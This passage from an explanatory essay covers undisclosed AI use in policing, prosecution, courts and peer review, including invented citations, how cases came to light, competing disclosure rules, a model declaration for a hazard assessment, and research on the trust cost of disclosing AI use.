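The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the paper came a week later, when the group reconsidered its decision and left it in place. But other AI output had reached the group before the ban. On 10 October the police commander wrote to the group's chair, who had asked for a clearer rationale. The letter described disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024, and the committee found that some of the letter's questionable claims came from an AI search. The police had been planning for away fans to attend, and their view of what had happened in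 Amsterdam was the "tipping point" that changed their minds.

In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, compares the police's claims with Dutch accounts and lists eight inaccuracies in the paper of 24 October. The paper described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently at the hands of a pro-Palestinian group.

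AI does not account for all of this. The paper also said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been on duty. Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200, and the chief constable later called the higher number a "professional assumption". Cooke attributed the one-sided picture to confirmation bias, because the force had come to see the fans as the danger and overstated the evidence for it. He also found that the oral briefing on the day of the ban did not repeat the errors in the letter, though the commanders would have had them in mind. The group might well have banned the fans even if nobody had used Copilot.

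#### The denials

The police twice denied using AI before admitting it. On 1 December 2025 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told the Home Affairs Committee that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping" and not from AI. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records the second denial, on 6 January. "We do not use AI," Guildford said, adding that an officer had found nothing in the football intelligence system and had then googled it. When the chair asked whether this meant Google's AI function, Guildford replied that, from what he had been told, it was just a Google search. Six days later he wrote to the committee that the match had come from Copilot.

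By then a member of the force had told Cooke's inspectors the same thing in an interview, calling the match "an AI hallucination". The committee accepted that Guildford had not deliberately misled it. Someone had used Copilot without authorisation, and others in the force knew this by 6 January, but nobody told Guildford before he gave evidence. The committee criticised him for not finding out. In similar investigations, a denial like his is weak evidence even when sincere, because a senior person who says that no one used AI is usually passing on what others have said, and the person who typed the query has the most to lose by speaking up.

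The admission came more than two months after the match was played without away fans, too late to change the decision. Guildford stepped down in January, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*. In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

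### A prosecutor's invented precedent

In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) in England reviewed whether to keep prosecuting a boy over something he had allegedly done at age 11. She decided to continue, and her written reasons referred three times to a 2024 appeal judgment, *R v J*, that does not exist. The region's chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the reference stayed in the record.

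It stayed there until October, when the CPS had to give the document to the boy's lawyers, who were challenging the decision in the High Court. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the CPS sent it on 7 October, and that by 15 October the prosecutor had explained the false citation in a witness statement. She said she had meant a different case, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions she relied on were not in that case either.

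The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome, and the prosecution continued. Their judgment does not mention AI. The *Guardian* understands that the cited case appeared in an AI summary during an internet search, but the CPS has said only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. The false citation is certain, while the AI use is likely but unproven. If the *Guardian* is right, the prosecutor may not have thought she was using AI, since search engines now put AI summaries above their results.

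### The victim's statement written by Copilot

Hidden AI text can also do harm without containing an invented fact. In one case, a man pleaded guilty to offences including grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade. A police officer then had to prepare the victim personal statement, in which a victim tells the court how the crime has affected them. The officer uploaded a transcript of the victim's interview to Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". In the prompt, the officer quoted the sentencing guideline, asked for a text that would put the offence in the higher harm category, and said the goal was the highest possible sentence.

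*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) explains how the courts dealt with the AI-generated statement. The sentencing judge saw that it read like advocacy and relied on only two facts from it, both of which the victim had also given in her interview: the attacker had worn a balaclava, and she had feared that he meant to kill her. The offender received 44 months in prison and cited the use of AI as one of his grounds for seeking to appeal. The Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable" but did not change the sentence, because the statement had not increased it. The force took the officer off frontline duties and is investigating the officer's conduct in this and other cases.

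In the terms used earlier, Copilot drafted the statement. The victim supplied the facts, but the emphasis came from the officer and the model, and emphasis is much of the evidence in a statement about harm. Dolan and Hill point out that police officers and lawyers have always helped witnesses write statements, and that this is proper as long as the content is the witness's own. An officer could have written an equally manipulative statement by hand, but Copilot made it quicker, and the prompt left an unusually explicit record of what the officer wanted.

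### Other cases in the courts and the police

A few more cases are known only in outline:

- In November 2026 the US Justice Department's internal ethics office disclosed that it had referred two of its lawyers for possible discipline. According to the ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026), the issues included giving confidential documents to a public AI platform and misleading a judge about how AI errors had got into a court filing. Only the second concerns concealment, and there the lawyer's explanation caused trouble as well as the errors.
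- In a lawsuit over millions of dollars, an expert witness had help from ChatGPT with his report, and this counted against him at trial, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. A court hears an expert for his own judgement, so even a report without errors raises the question of whose opinion it contains.
- A British trial stopped after it emerged that the complainant had prepared for court with AI-generated documents, as So (2026) reports in *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use*. A witness is supposed to give her own recollection, which rehearsing from an AI's version of events could alter without her noticing.
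- A senior Derbyshire detective faces an IOPC investigation for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions*. If true, this is AI judging rather than drafting.

A Derbyshire officer is also under criminal investigation over claims of fabricating evidence with AI (Beschizza, 2026, *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence*). This would be fabrication whatever tool the officer had used. Thorne (2026) reports in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* that police forces in England and Wales were told in October 2026 to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements.

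### Why one count gives 25 cases and another 100

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, searched the published judgments of courts in England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises the count, which the Bureau shared with the *Guardian*. The cases include the victim's statement and a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, in which a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. In another, a junior solicitor quoted a statute that does not exist. Unusually, the judge in that case could see exactly what the AI had supplied, by reading the solicitor's chat logs.

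Matthew Lee, a London barrister, keeps a tracker of such incidents that is four times as long. In February 2025 he knew of two or three UK cases. His list had 76 entries on 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later.

The tracker is longer mainly because it has a broader scope. It includes entries from before 2026, covers Scotland as well as England and Wales, and takes in employment, tax and immigration tribunals. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, explains that it mixes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors with related false citations, and that it counts entries rather than separate judgments. A person's appearance on the list therefore does not establish that they used AI. Lawyers and law firms make up only 18% of the entries, while people representing themselves make up 64%.

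The rapid growth in the autumn of 2026 is also hard to interpret. More people may be submitting unchecked AI text to the courts, or judges and opposing parties may have become quicker to suspect it, and judges more willing to say so in their judgments. Lee had expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

The list also depends on which decisions are published. The Employment Tribunal, the First-tier Tribunal and the Upper Tribunal account for 61% of the entries. The County Court accounts for only 5%, although it handles a large share of ordinary civil claims. Lee told the *Guardian* that the true number could be much higher because many lower-court decisions go unpublished.

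### How the cases came to light

| Case | What gave it away | What happened to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | An academic noticed an invented book | Deloitte kept its findings and repaid part of the fee |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | Journalists looked for papers that did not exist | Deloitte kept its recommendations |
| West Midlands Police | The match was not in any record, and a member of the force told inspectors about Copilot | The ban stood and the match went ahead without away fans |
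| Crown Prosecution Service | The boy's lawyers looked up a nonexistent judgment | The prosecution continued |
| Victim's statement | The judge noticed the rhetoric, and the AI use became a ground of appeal | The sentence stood |
| US Justice Department | AI errors in a court filing and confidential documents on a public AI platform | The ethics office referred both lawyers |
| Expert witness | The use of ChatGPT came out at trial | It counted against the expert |
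| Halted British trial | The complainant's AI-generated preparation documents | The trial stopped |

Deloitte's two reports, the police paper and the prosecutor's reasons each referred to a book, paper, match or judgment that did not exist, which anyone could have discovered by searching for it. If the AI had referred to real ones, all four documents would probably have passed as human work.

Finding an error also takes a reader with the means and a motive to check for it. The prosecutor's superior reviewed her document but missed the invented case, which stayed in the file for more than five months. The boy's lawyers caught it about a week after they got the document. Many of the known cases come from courts, partly because each side has a reason to check the other's sources. The owner of the ammonia plant has no opponent reading the hazard report, and a rating of "unlikely" has no citation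 to look up.

The effect on the record can be large, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose professionals sign 10,000 reports with hidden AI use in a year, and the AI invents a source in 4% of them, or 400. If someone outside checks the sources in a tenth of the reports and traces half of the errors to AI, 20 cases become public. All 20 contain an invented source, although 96% of the 10,000 reports do not. Suppose hidden use doubles to 20,000 reports the next year, while better models invent sources in only 1%. If the same proportions are checked and traced, 10 cases become public, half as many as the year before despite the rise in hidden use.

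Because sound work rarely gives anyone a reason to investigate, known cases make hidden AI use look rarer than it is and the typical AI contribution look worse than it is. ICML's 2026 reviewing round gives some idea of how much AI use goes undetected, since the share of surveyed reviewers who admitted breaking the ban on AI use was many times the share of reviews that the hidden instructions exposed. The ICML organisers were deliberately looking for AI use, which hardly anyone does with a hazard assessment or an audit file.

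The selection is not perfect. The victim's statement drew attention because of its tone, and its two important facts were true. The allegation against the Derbyshire detective is about who made the decisions, regardless of whether they were good. Such cases tend to depend on a surviving prompt, a witness or an investigator with access to someone's account, and few people who rely on a professional's work have any of these.

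The last column of the table shows that the decision usually stood, but the reasons varied, so it also isn't evidence that hidden AI use is harmless. In the two English court cases, judges considered the error and explained why it had not changed the result. For the two consulting reports, the assurance that nothing important had changed came from Deloitte, which had an interest in saying so. In Birmingham, the ban stood because the match was over before anyone outside the force knew it had used Copilot.

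## Disclosure rules in publishing and the courts

Deloitte's corrected report for the Australian government named an AI system but did not make clear what the system had done. A good disclosure rule prevents such uninformative declarations. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which AI help people must declare, who declares it and to whom, how much detail they give, what records they keep, and who answers for errors. Publishers and courts have often made these decisions differently.

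The most detailed recent legal proposals come from the Civil Justice Council (CJC), which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales. A CJC working group published an interim report in February 2026 and a final one in October. The final report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. None is binding until the committee that writes the courts' procedural rules adopts it.

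### Which AI help people must declare

The broadest disclosure rules cover any use of AI. For its 2026 round, ICLR told authors and reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM. Such a rule is easy to understand, and nobody has to judge whether their own use was serious enough to mention. But if 90 of 100 papers carry a declaration, readers learn almost nothing from it about any one paper. ICLR set a higher threshold for punishment, announcing that it would reject papers without review for undisclosed "extensive" use.

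ICLR's newer *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* notes that AI help ranges from formulating proofs to formatting tables. It lists common research tasks and marks the ones for which authors need to disclose AI use. Someone has to keep the list up to date, but authors can look up a task instead of guessing.

Most publishers, like *Nature*, exempt light editing from disclosure. Elsevier exempts basic checks of grammar and spelling. Sage's distinction between generative and assistive tools is harder to apply, because an author can ask ChatGPT to fix only commas, and software sold as a grammar checker may offer to rewrite a whole paragraph.

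ICML's 2026 rules for reviewers restrict AI use rather than requiring people to declare it, but they draw unusually exact lines. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain that some researchers see LLMs as a chance to improve peer review and others as a grave danger to academia, so the conference offered two policies. Policy A bans LLMs from reviewing altogether. Under Policy B, ICML lets reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish the review. They may not:

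- ask it about the paper's strengths or weaknesses
- ask it to suggest key points for the review
- ask it to suggest an outline
- have it write the full review.

Policy B therefore permits polishing and forbids drafting and judging. The weak point is the permission to use an LLM for understanding. Suppose a reviewer asks it to explain the proof of a theorem, and it replies that the third step follows from a standard lemma. She will probably not look for a flaw in that step, although she never asked whether the proof was correct. The model has then done some of the judging within the letter of the rule. (Whether a conference can enforce a line between polishing and drafting is a separate problem.)

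#### Witnesses, experts and lawyers

The CJC working group set a different threshold for each kind of court document, because courts rely on each for a different reason.

Court rules require a witness of fact to describe what she saw or did in her own words wherever practicable. Polishing is the least worrying kind of AI help in research, but the wording of a witness statement is part of the evidence. If a model changes "he came towards me" to "he advanced on me", the difference could matter to a judge deciding whether someone acted in self-defence. The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), therefore proposed a declaration for trial statements that nobody had used AI to generate the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. The final report uses more general wording. Witnesses would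 declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's substantive content, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026).

Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, notes that this declaration would not prevent the use of any particular tool. In practice, it would still prohibit certain results. If an AI has reshaped a witness's account, she can't truthfully sign the declaration, so she would have to give the account herself.

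Experts, by contrast, would declare any use of AI that generated or influenced the substance of their report, because they may rely on AI-generated material if they identify and explain it. For example, if a forensic accountant has an AI sort 40,000 invoices, the court needs to know how well it sorted them. The Civil Justice Council gave two reasons for requiring disclosure. Hidden use can put false evidence before a court, as happened in Minnesota when an expert's AI-assisted report included misinformation. It can also give one side's expert an advantage that the other side doesn't know about. The council cited a 2025 survey in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses had used AI in that role.

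Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in their statements of case (which set out each side's claims) or in their written arguments. The Civil Justice Council reasoned that a named lawyer already takes professional responsibility for these documents. It also feared that declarations would raise more questions for the court and add to delays. Finally, it expected AI to become so built into legal software that lawyers would struggle to say when they had used it.

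Another reason to treat argument and evidence differently is that a judge can test a legal argument, whoever wrote it, by reading the cases it cites, but has no comparable way to test a witness's memory. The objection is that people don't always check the cases, and even the Crown Prosecution Service missed an invented precedent in its own file.

Some American courts require disclosure of AI use. In the Northern District of Texas, anyone who files a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page, under a separate heading. In New South Wales, Australia, an affidavit or witness statement must state that AI did not generate its content. A lawyer there who used AI for written submissions must verify in the document that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. Singapore's courts do not require a declaration in advance, but they may ask for one.

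| Work | Rule | AI help that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | ICLR 2026 | Any LLM use |
| Research paper | ICLR's newer policy | Tasks marked on a list |
| Peer review | ICML 2026, Policy B | No declaration, but drafting and judging are forbidden |
| Witness statement | CJC proposal | Generating or influencing the substance (the witness declares that this did not happen) |
| Expert report | CJC proposal | Generating or influencing the substance (the expert declares that this did happen) |
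| Lawyer's argument | CJC proposal | None |
| Lawyer's argument | Northern District of Texas | Any generative AI used to prepare the brief |

The New South Wales rule for submissions seems better targeted than the Texan one. It requires lawyers to confirm that every case they cite exists, which deals with invented citations, the best-documented harm from AI in legal argument. The Texan rule requires a first-page notice that AI helped, so the judge still has to check the citations.

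### The complaint about "influenced"

Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers have objected to the CJC's wording because they worry that even routine preparation and research could count as "influencing" a witness's evidence. The law firm Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* had earlier warned that features for summarising or suggesting wording could breach the interim proposal if they altered the language or structure of the witness's account.

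The complaint is fair. A witness in a contract dispute might ask a chatbot what a witness statement usually covers, then write hers by hand. She might include a paragraph about a phone call because the chatbot mentioned that phone calls can matter. Her memory of the call would be her own, but she wouldn't have written the paragraph without the chatbot, so it is unclear whether AI influenced the substance. Legal Futures reports that the working group wanted to focus on the result of AI use rather than the tool. That helps settle which software counts, but it doesn't help this witness, who would have to know what she would have written otherwise.

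Dropping "influenced" and keeping only "generated" would leave a worse gap, because a witness could rehearse with an AI's version of events for a week and then dictate a statement entirely in her own words. The British trial that stopped over a complainant's AI-generated preparation documents shows that courts care about this kind of influence. The Local Government Lawyer account of the July consultation outcome suggests that the working group found witness statements difficult. The group was still asking then whether any form of disclosure would help the administration of justice or merely complicate it.

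A witness could declare whether an AI had suggested a fact, removed one, or changed how she described one, instead of judging how it affected her statement. She could answer from memory or from her chat history, without having to imagine what she would have written without the AI. These questions would miss some influence, such as a half-remembered AI summary in a search result, but they would catch the AI rewriting that worried the council. The witness would probably not have to declare the chatbot that prompted the paragraph about the phone call, since it suggested a topic and no fact.

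### Who declares

The person who signs a document is the obvious one to declare any AI use in it, but she may not know about all of it. For trial witness statements, the Civil Justice Council's interim proposal required the declaration from the lawyer who helped prepare the statement, whereas the final version requires it from the witness. Each knows something the other doesn't, since the lawyer knows what the firm's software did to the interview transcript and the witness knows what she typed into an AI tool on her phone.

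The chief constable of West Midlands Police denied AI use because nobody had told him about it. When several people prepare a piece of work, a disclosure rule therefore needs two steps. Each contributor first tells the signatory in writing about their own AI use, and the signatory then declares all of it. This takes a few emails, and it prevents signatories who never asked from using the excuse that nobody told them.

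Publishing rules usually address authors and reviewers separately, and ICLR's 2026 policy covered both. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to describe their AI use and warns reviewers that confidentiality may rule out uploading a manuscript to an AI system.

Some disclosure rules don't cover people who represent themselves in court, although most entries in Matthew Lee's list of British AI incidents concern them. The CJC group could consider only lawyers and experts. Its interim report said that a declaration from people representing themselves would at least warn the court that material might be fictitious, but that they might ignore the requirement. The final report recommends urgent work on guidance for them. By contrast, a 2025 order by José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in the Eastern District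 of Pennsylvania, applies both to lawyers and to people without one.

### To whom, and when

A declaration should reach everyone who relies on the work, which often means more than one audience. ICMJE asks authors to report AI use in the cover letter, for the editor, and in the paper, for all readers. ICLR's newer policy uses both the submission form and a mandatory section of the paper. This section doesn't count towards the page limit, which is sensible because authors who are short of space would otherwise have a reason to say little.

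Lawyers have at least two audiences, the client and the court. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, have one guideline on communication, disclosure and consent and another on candor, accuracy and court submissions. A client might want to know that AI did the research because it affects the bill or because confidential papers went to an outside company, but neither concern matters much to a judge. The guidelines advise lawyers on their ethical duties, whereas an order like Judge Arteaga's binds everyone who files in his cases.

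A reviewer who uploads an unpublished paper to a chatbot has already passed it to a third party, and a truthful declaration afterwards can't undo that. For this reason, NeurIPS banned reviewers in 2026 from uploading submissions to chatbots. The ban protects the authors' ideas but doesn't by itself ensure that a human does the judging, since a reviewer could describe the paper in her own words and ask a chatbot for its likely weaknesses.

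ICML dealt with confidentiality by restricting which AI tools reviewers may use and by requiring authors' consent. Policy B lets reviewers feed submissions only to services that don't train on logged data and that limit how long they keep it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues add in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers may use LLMs only if the paper's authors consent. The authors therefore know in advance that a reviewer may use AI, but not whether one did.

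The CJC group rejected a requirement for parties to ask the court's permission before using AI. A permission rule would give the court more control, but every routine use would require an application and a decision. Telling the other person informally takes less work. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the working group, advises experts to check on receiving their instructions whether they may use AI, and to tell the solicitor how they intend to use it even if the instructions don't mention AI. Data protection or intellectual property restrictions may prevent this use, and it is better to find this out before uploading anything.

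Smith also asked experts to start disclosing AI use to courts immediately, before the new rule arrives. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that she warned a conference of expert witnesses in November that those who don't properly indicate AI use that may "directly or even indirectly" influence their evidence can expect searching questions in cross-examination. She described the main risk as the erosion of independent judgement. Waiting is a poor strategy for experts because the duties of independence and transparency already exist, and an opposing barrister can already ask about AI.

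### How much detail

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist who reviewed for the algorithms conference SODA 2027, thinks most declarations of AI use contain too little detail. SODA required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer says the rule looked sensible but was so vague and full of loopholes that it was "effectively useless". Authors who broke it wasted reviewers' time and were rarely disciplined, and only a few of the well-intentioned ones gave enough detail to help. One group admitted in their reply to reviewers that LLMs had generated their entire submission and that they had never read it. They were testing whether such papers could get past human referees.

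Kretschmer concludes that journals and conferences in mathematics should urgently require detailed disclosure, and that authors should err on the side of more detail than strictly necessary. He opens his own essay with such a disclosure. He names the model (GPT-5.6 Sol) and says he used it to find examples of computer use in mathematics, search for legal precedent, recall words he knew only by definition, and help with the bibliography. He then states that he wrote all of the text. Readers can therefore see that an AI found the legal precedents and that Kretschmer is responsible for the argument.

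His disclosure is useful because it lists which tool he used for each task. A declaration that named only the model would not distinguish an author who used it for synonyms from one who used it for the whole proof. Detailed disclosure might not have stopped the authors who never read their own paper, since people willing to submit such a paper are probably willing to write a misleading declaration too. Reviewers benefit mainly when authors are honest, because they can then spend their limited time on the parts that an AI produced.

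Judge Arteaga's order asks for even more. Anyone who used generative AI to prepare a filing must:

1. disclose that they used it
2. identify precisely which portions contain generated content
3. name the tool and explain how they used it
4. certify that they verified every citation to the law or the record.

The second item becomes hard to answer once a lawyer has rewritten an AI draft three times, because many sentences then mix her words with the model's. The Texas rule avoids most of this work by first requiring only disclosure that AI was used, and the judge can then ask which parts if they matter. This would be the wrong order for safety work, because the fire service may not know to ask.

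The CJC recommended that experts disclose enough information for opponents and the court to test their evidence. Smith expects this to include the expert's method and confirmation that AI was appropriate for the purpose, but the tool's name only in exceptional cases. The interim report had proposed that experts always name the tool. Judges and editors are often more interested in the name than they should be, since an accountant's use of a particular model is little evidence of whether he checked its calculations.

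The Civil Justice Council also worried that a signatory who names an AI tool may seem to shift responsibility onto the software. Its working group eventually rejected a general duty on lawyers to name the tools they use. The case for naming tools is stronger in engineering, because nobody can trace a model's blind spot to the plants it affects without knowing the model's name and version. A careful rule could require engineers to record both, even where it excludes these details from the declaration.

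### What people must keep

The value of a declaration depends on what someone can later check it against. The interim CJC report pointed out that a witness statement prepared with AI could mislead unless a rule required lawyers to keep records, notes or audio of the interview. A recording lets anyone compare the statement with what the witness said, while a court without one has only two people's recollections of the conversation.

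Conferences generally ask reviewers for much less. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay about ICML's 2026 round, argues that reviewers should disclose how and how much they used AI and keep evidence that others can audit. Its main objection is to judgement that nobody can trace. The extra work is small for reviewers whose chatbot saves conversations automatically, but those who chose a service because it keeps data only briefly would have to save a copy. ICML's privacy condition is therefore in tension with a duty to keep prompts, and a conference that wants both has to say where reviewers should store the copies.

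In litigation, prompts can also reveal legal strategy. The interim CJC report predicted disputes over whether a party that uses AI to search documents must hand over its prompts and the tests it ran on them, though it reported no known case in which a court had needed to intervene. For a hazard assessment, the simplest solution is for the engineer to keep everything, as North Carolina's rule would require, and show it only if someone with a stake in the plant asks.

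### Who answers for errors

In both publishing and law, the person who signs a document is responsible for everything in it, including what an AI contributed. ICLR holds authors and reviewers responsible for their LLM's output. ICMJE and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, reject chatbots as authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. English courts can admonish lawyers who cite invented cases, make them pay costs, refer them to their regulator or, in serious cases, begin contempt proceedings.

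The rules differ in whom they punish. At ICML, Agarwal and colleagues warned that misconduct such as submitting low-quality AI-generated papers could lead to the rejection of every paper by any co-author of the offending one, even a co-author who didn't know. A professor with twenty papers under review could lose all of them because of what one student did, which gives senior researchers a strong reason to check what their groups submit. But the rule also punishes people who did nothing wrong, and it gives a co-author who discovers the misconduct late a strong reason to keep quiet. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* reports that the conference rejected 497 papers linked to 506 reviewers who had broken the LLM rules they had agreed to.

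ICLR was more cautious about proof. It used detection software to find suspicious papers but promised to act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims. This protects innocent authors from a detector's mistakes, but undisclosed AI use without visible errors goes unpunished even though the rule forbids it.

Accepting responsibility can also replace a declaration altogether. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Anyone who uses an AI system in a professional capacity to generate or manipulate such text must disclose that it is artificial. The duty falls away if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (There is also an exception for uses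 that the law authorises in fighting crime. Article 50(2) puts a separate duty on AI providers, who must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way.)

The exception follows the same reasoning as the CJC's treatment of lawyers, that a declaration is unnecessary when a named person is accountable. This works reasonably well for newspapers, because readers can complain and rivals look for mistakes, but it could remove most of the duty to disclose for consulting reports. If Deloitte had written its welfare report for a European government, the firm could have pointed to its internal review, and a department that published the report would have held editorial responsibility. Article 50(4) doesn't specify how thorough the review has to be.

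The article would offer little to people who rely on a hazard assessment in any case. The engineer is hardly publishing her report to inform the public when she sends it to an owner, an insurer and a fire service. Even if the article did apply, she would say that she had reviewed the text and signed it. Her readers need to know whether she formed the judgements, and they can't learn that from a reviewer's signature.

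### A model declaration for a hazard assessment

The engineer with the ammonia plant needs a declaration that is short enough for a fire officer to read and specific enough to be wrong if she is hiding something. Suppose she walked the site and listed fourteen hazards first, asked an AI afterwards what she had missed, and let it draft two sections from her notes. Her declaration might read:

> **Use of AI in this assessment.** I identified hazards 1 to 14 during my site visit on 3 March, before using any AI. On 5 March I gave [model and version] the plant drawings and my list and asked what I had missed. It suggested five more hazards. I added one (hazard 15, liquid ammonia trapped between two closed valves) and rejected four. Appendix C gives my reasons. I chose every rating and safeguard, and no AI suggested, removed or changed any of them. The model drafted sections 2 and 6 from my notes.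 I checked each factual statement in them against the drawings or on site, including the statement that the ventilation starts when the gas alarm sounds. I do not know how often this model misses hazards in ammonia plants, so the fact that it found no others is weak evidence that there are none. The owner agreed on 27 February that I could upload the drawings to this service. I have kept my dated site notes, all prompts and all outputs, and the owner, the insurer and the fire service may ask to see them. My colleague who prepared the pipework drawings told me in writing that she used no AI. I am responsible for the whole assessment, including anything an AI contributed.

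Under the declaration, an engineer discloses AI use if the AI suggested, removed or changed a hazard, a rating or a safeguard, so she doesn't have to work out whether it "influenced" her. The declaration doesn't cover spelling or grammar corrections, because knowing about them wouldn't change how any reader treats the plant. An engineer who used AI only to improve her English could shorten the declaration to two sentences, one saying that no AI suggested or changed any hazard, rating or safeguard, and one accepting responsibility.

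Polishing a hazard report with a model needs a little more care than polishing a research paper. If the model turns "the valve may stick" into "the valve could occasionally stick", it has changed the stated likelihood while improving the style. The engineer would have to notice this and either restore her wording or declare the change. This is a burden, but anyone who signs a hazard report should reread those sentences anyway.

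The first paragraph gives the order of events because starting from the AI's list could have narrowed her own search, as in Siddique's model. The dates also give an investigator something to check. If the site notes contain nine hazards, or the chat history begins on 2 March, the declaration is false. The same records could not disprove a vaguer statement such as "AI assisted with this report".

By contrast, if the engineer who uploaded the drawings, took the AI's list and changed two ratings wrote the first two paragraphs honestly, they would read, "The model proposed all fourteen hazards and all the ratings. I changed two ratings." The owner would then probably, and rightly, ask for another assessment. Under the American engineering society's reading of its code, she shouldn't have signed, even if she declared the AI's role. To conceal that role, she would have to write several specific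 lies instead of leaving something out.

This declaration contains most of what Judge Arteaga asks for, and it names the model, which is more than Smith expects of experts. Smith would also want a reason to think the model suits the task. The engineer can't give a strong one, because few people have measured how well LLMs find hazards in refrigeration plants, and admits this in the paragraph on limits. An insurer who reads that paragraph may decide to pay for a second engineer, who should be told not to start from the same model.

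Declaring AI use also has a drawback, because judges have begun to discount experts' work that relied heavily on it. In a 2026 family case that So describes, a social worker had used Copilot for parenting and carer assessments. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the report and could not give it considerable weight. An engineer who reads about the case may wonder whether her own declaration about hazard 15 will make the owner trust the other fourteen less.

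## Why people conceal AI use and what makes them declare it

An engineer who worries that the owner will trust her less if she declares AI help is probably right. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and disclosing AI use lowered trust in every experiment. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor graded with AI, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work, did not prevent the loss of trust.

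### What a declaration costs

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann later investigated why disclosing AI use lowers trust. They had 94 people read a letter in which a warehouse's managing director dismissed a worker. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Those who knew about ChatGPT trusted him less. They found his way of working less typical, which made him seem less committed and less authentic. The experiment compares disclosure with silence, which is the choice facing someone who has used AI. But a dismissal letter is a harsh test, because people object much more to AI in social tasks than in technical ones such as writing code, according to the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*.

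*People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University on how people judge colleagues who use AI, with more than 4,400 participants. In one, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help, and rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the others. In another, 1,718 people chose between job candidates, knowing their own pay depended on the candidate's performance. Those who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to choose candidates who used it daily. The penalty disappeared when the task clearly suited AI. The participants judged strangers from a few lines of text, so an owner may judge an engineer they have known for ten years less harshly.

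Two experiments on code review help show when the penalty for using AI shrinks. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, had 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company rate identical code. They rated the author's competence 9% lower if they believed the author had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code, randomly labeled with the author's seniority and AI use. The AI label had no detectable effect, but a junior job title lowered ratings of both the code and its author.

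The table gives effects in standard deviations, so −0.46 means that the average rating fell by nearly half the typical spread in ratings.

| Who judged | What they judged | Effect of AI use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | Trust in the managing director | −0.46 | Schilke and Reimann |
| Chinese company, engineers who had not adopted AI | Author's competence | −0.46 | Acar and colleagues, cited by Butler and colleagues |
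| Chinese company, engineers who had adopted AI | Author's competence | −0.02 | Acar and colleagues, cited by Butler and colleagues |
| Microsoft engineers | Author's competence | −0.07 (not distinguishable from zero) | Butler and colleagues |

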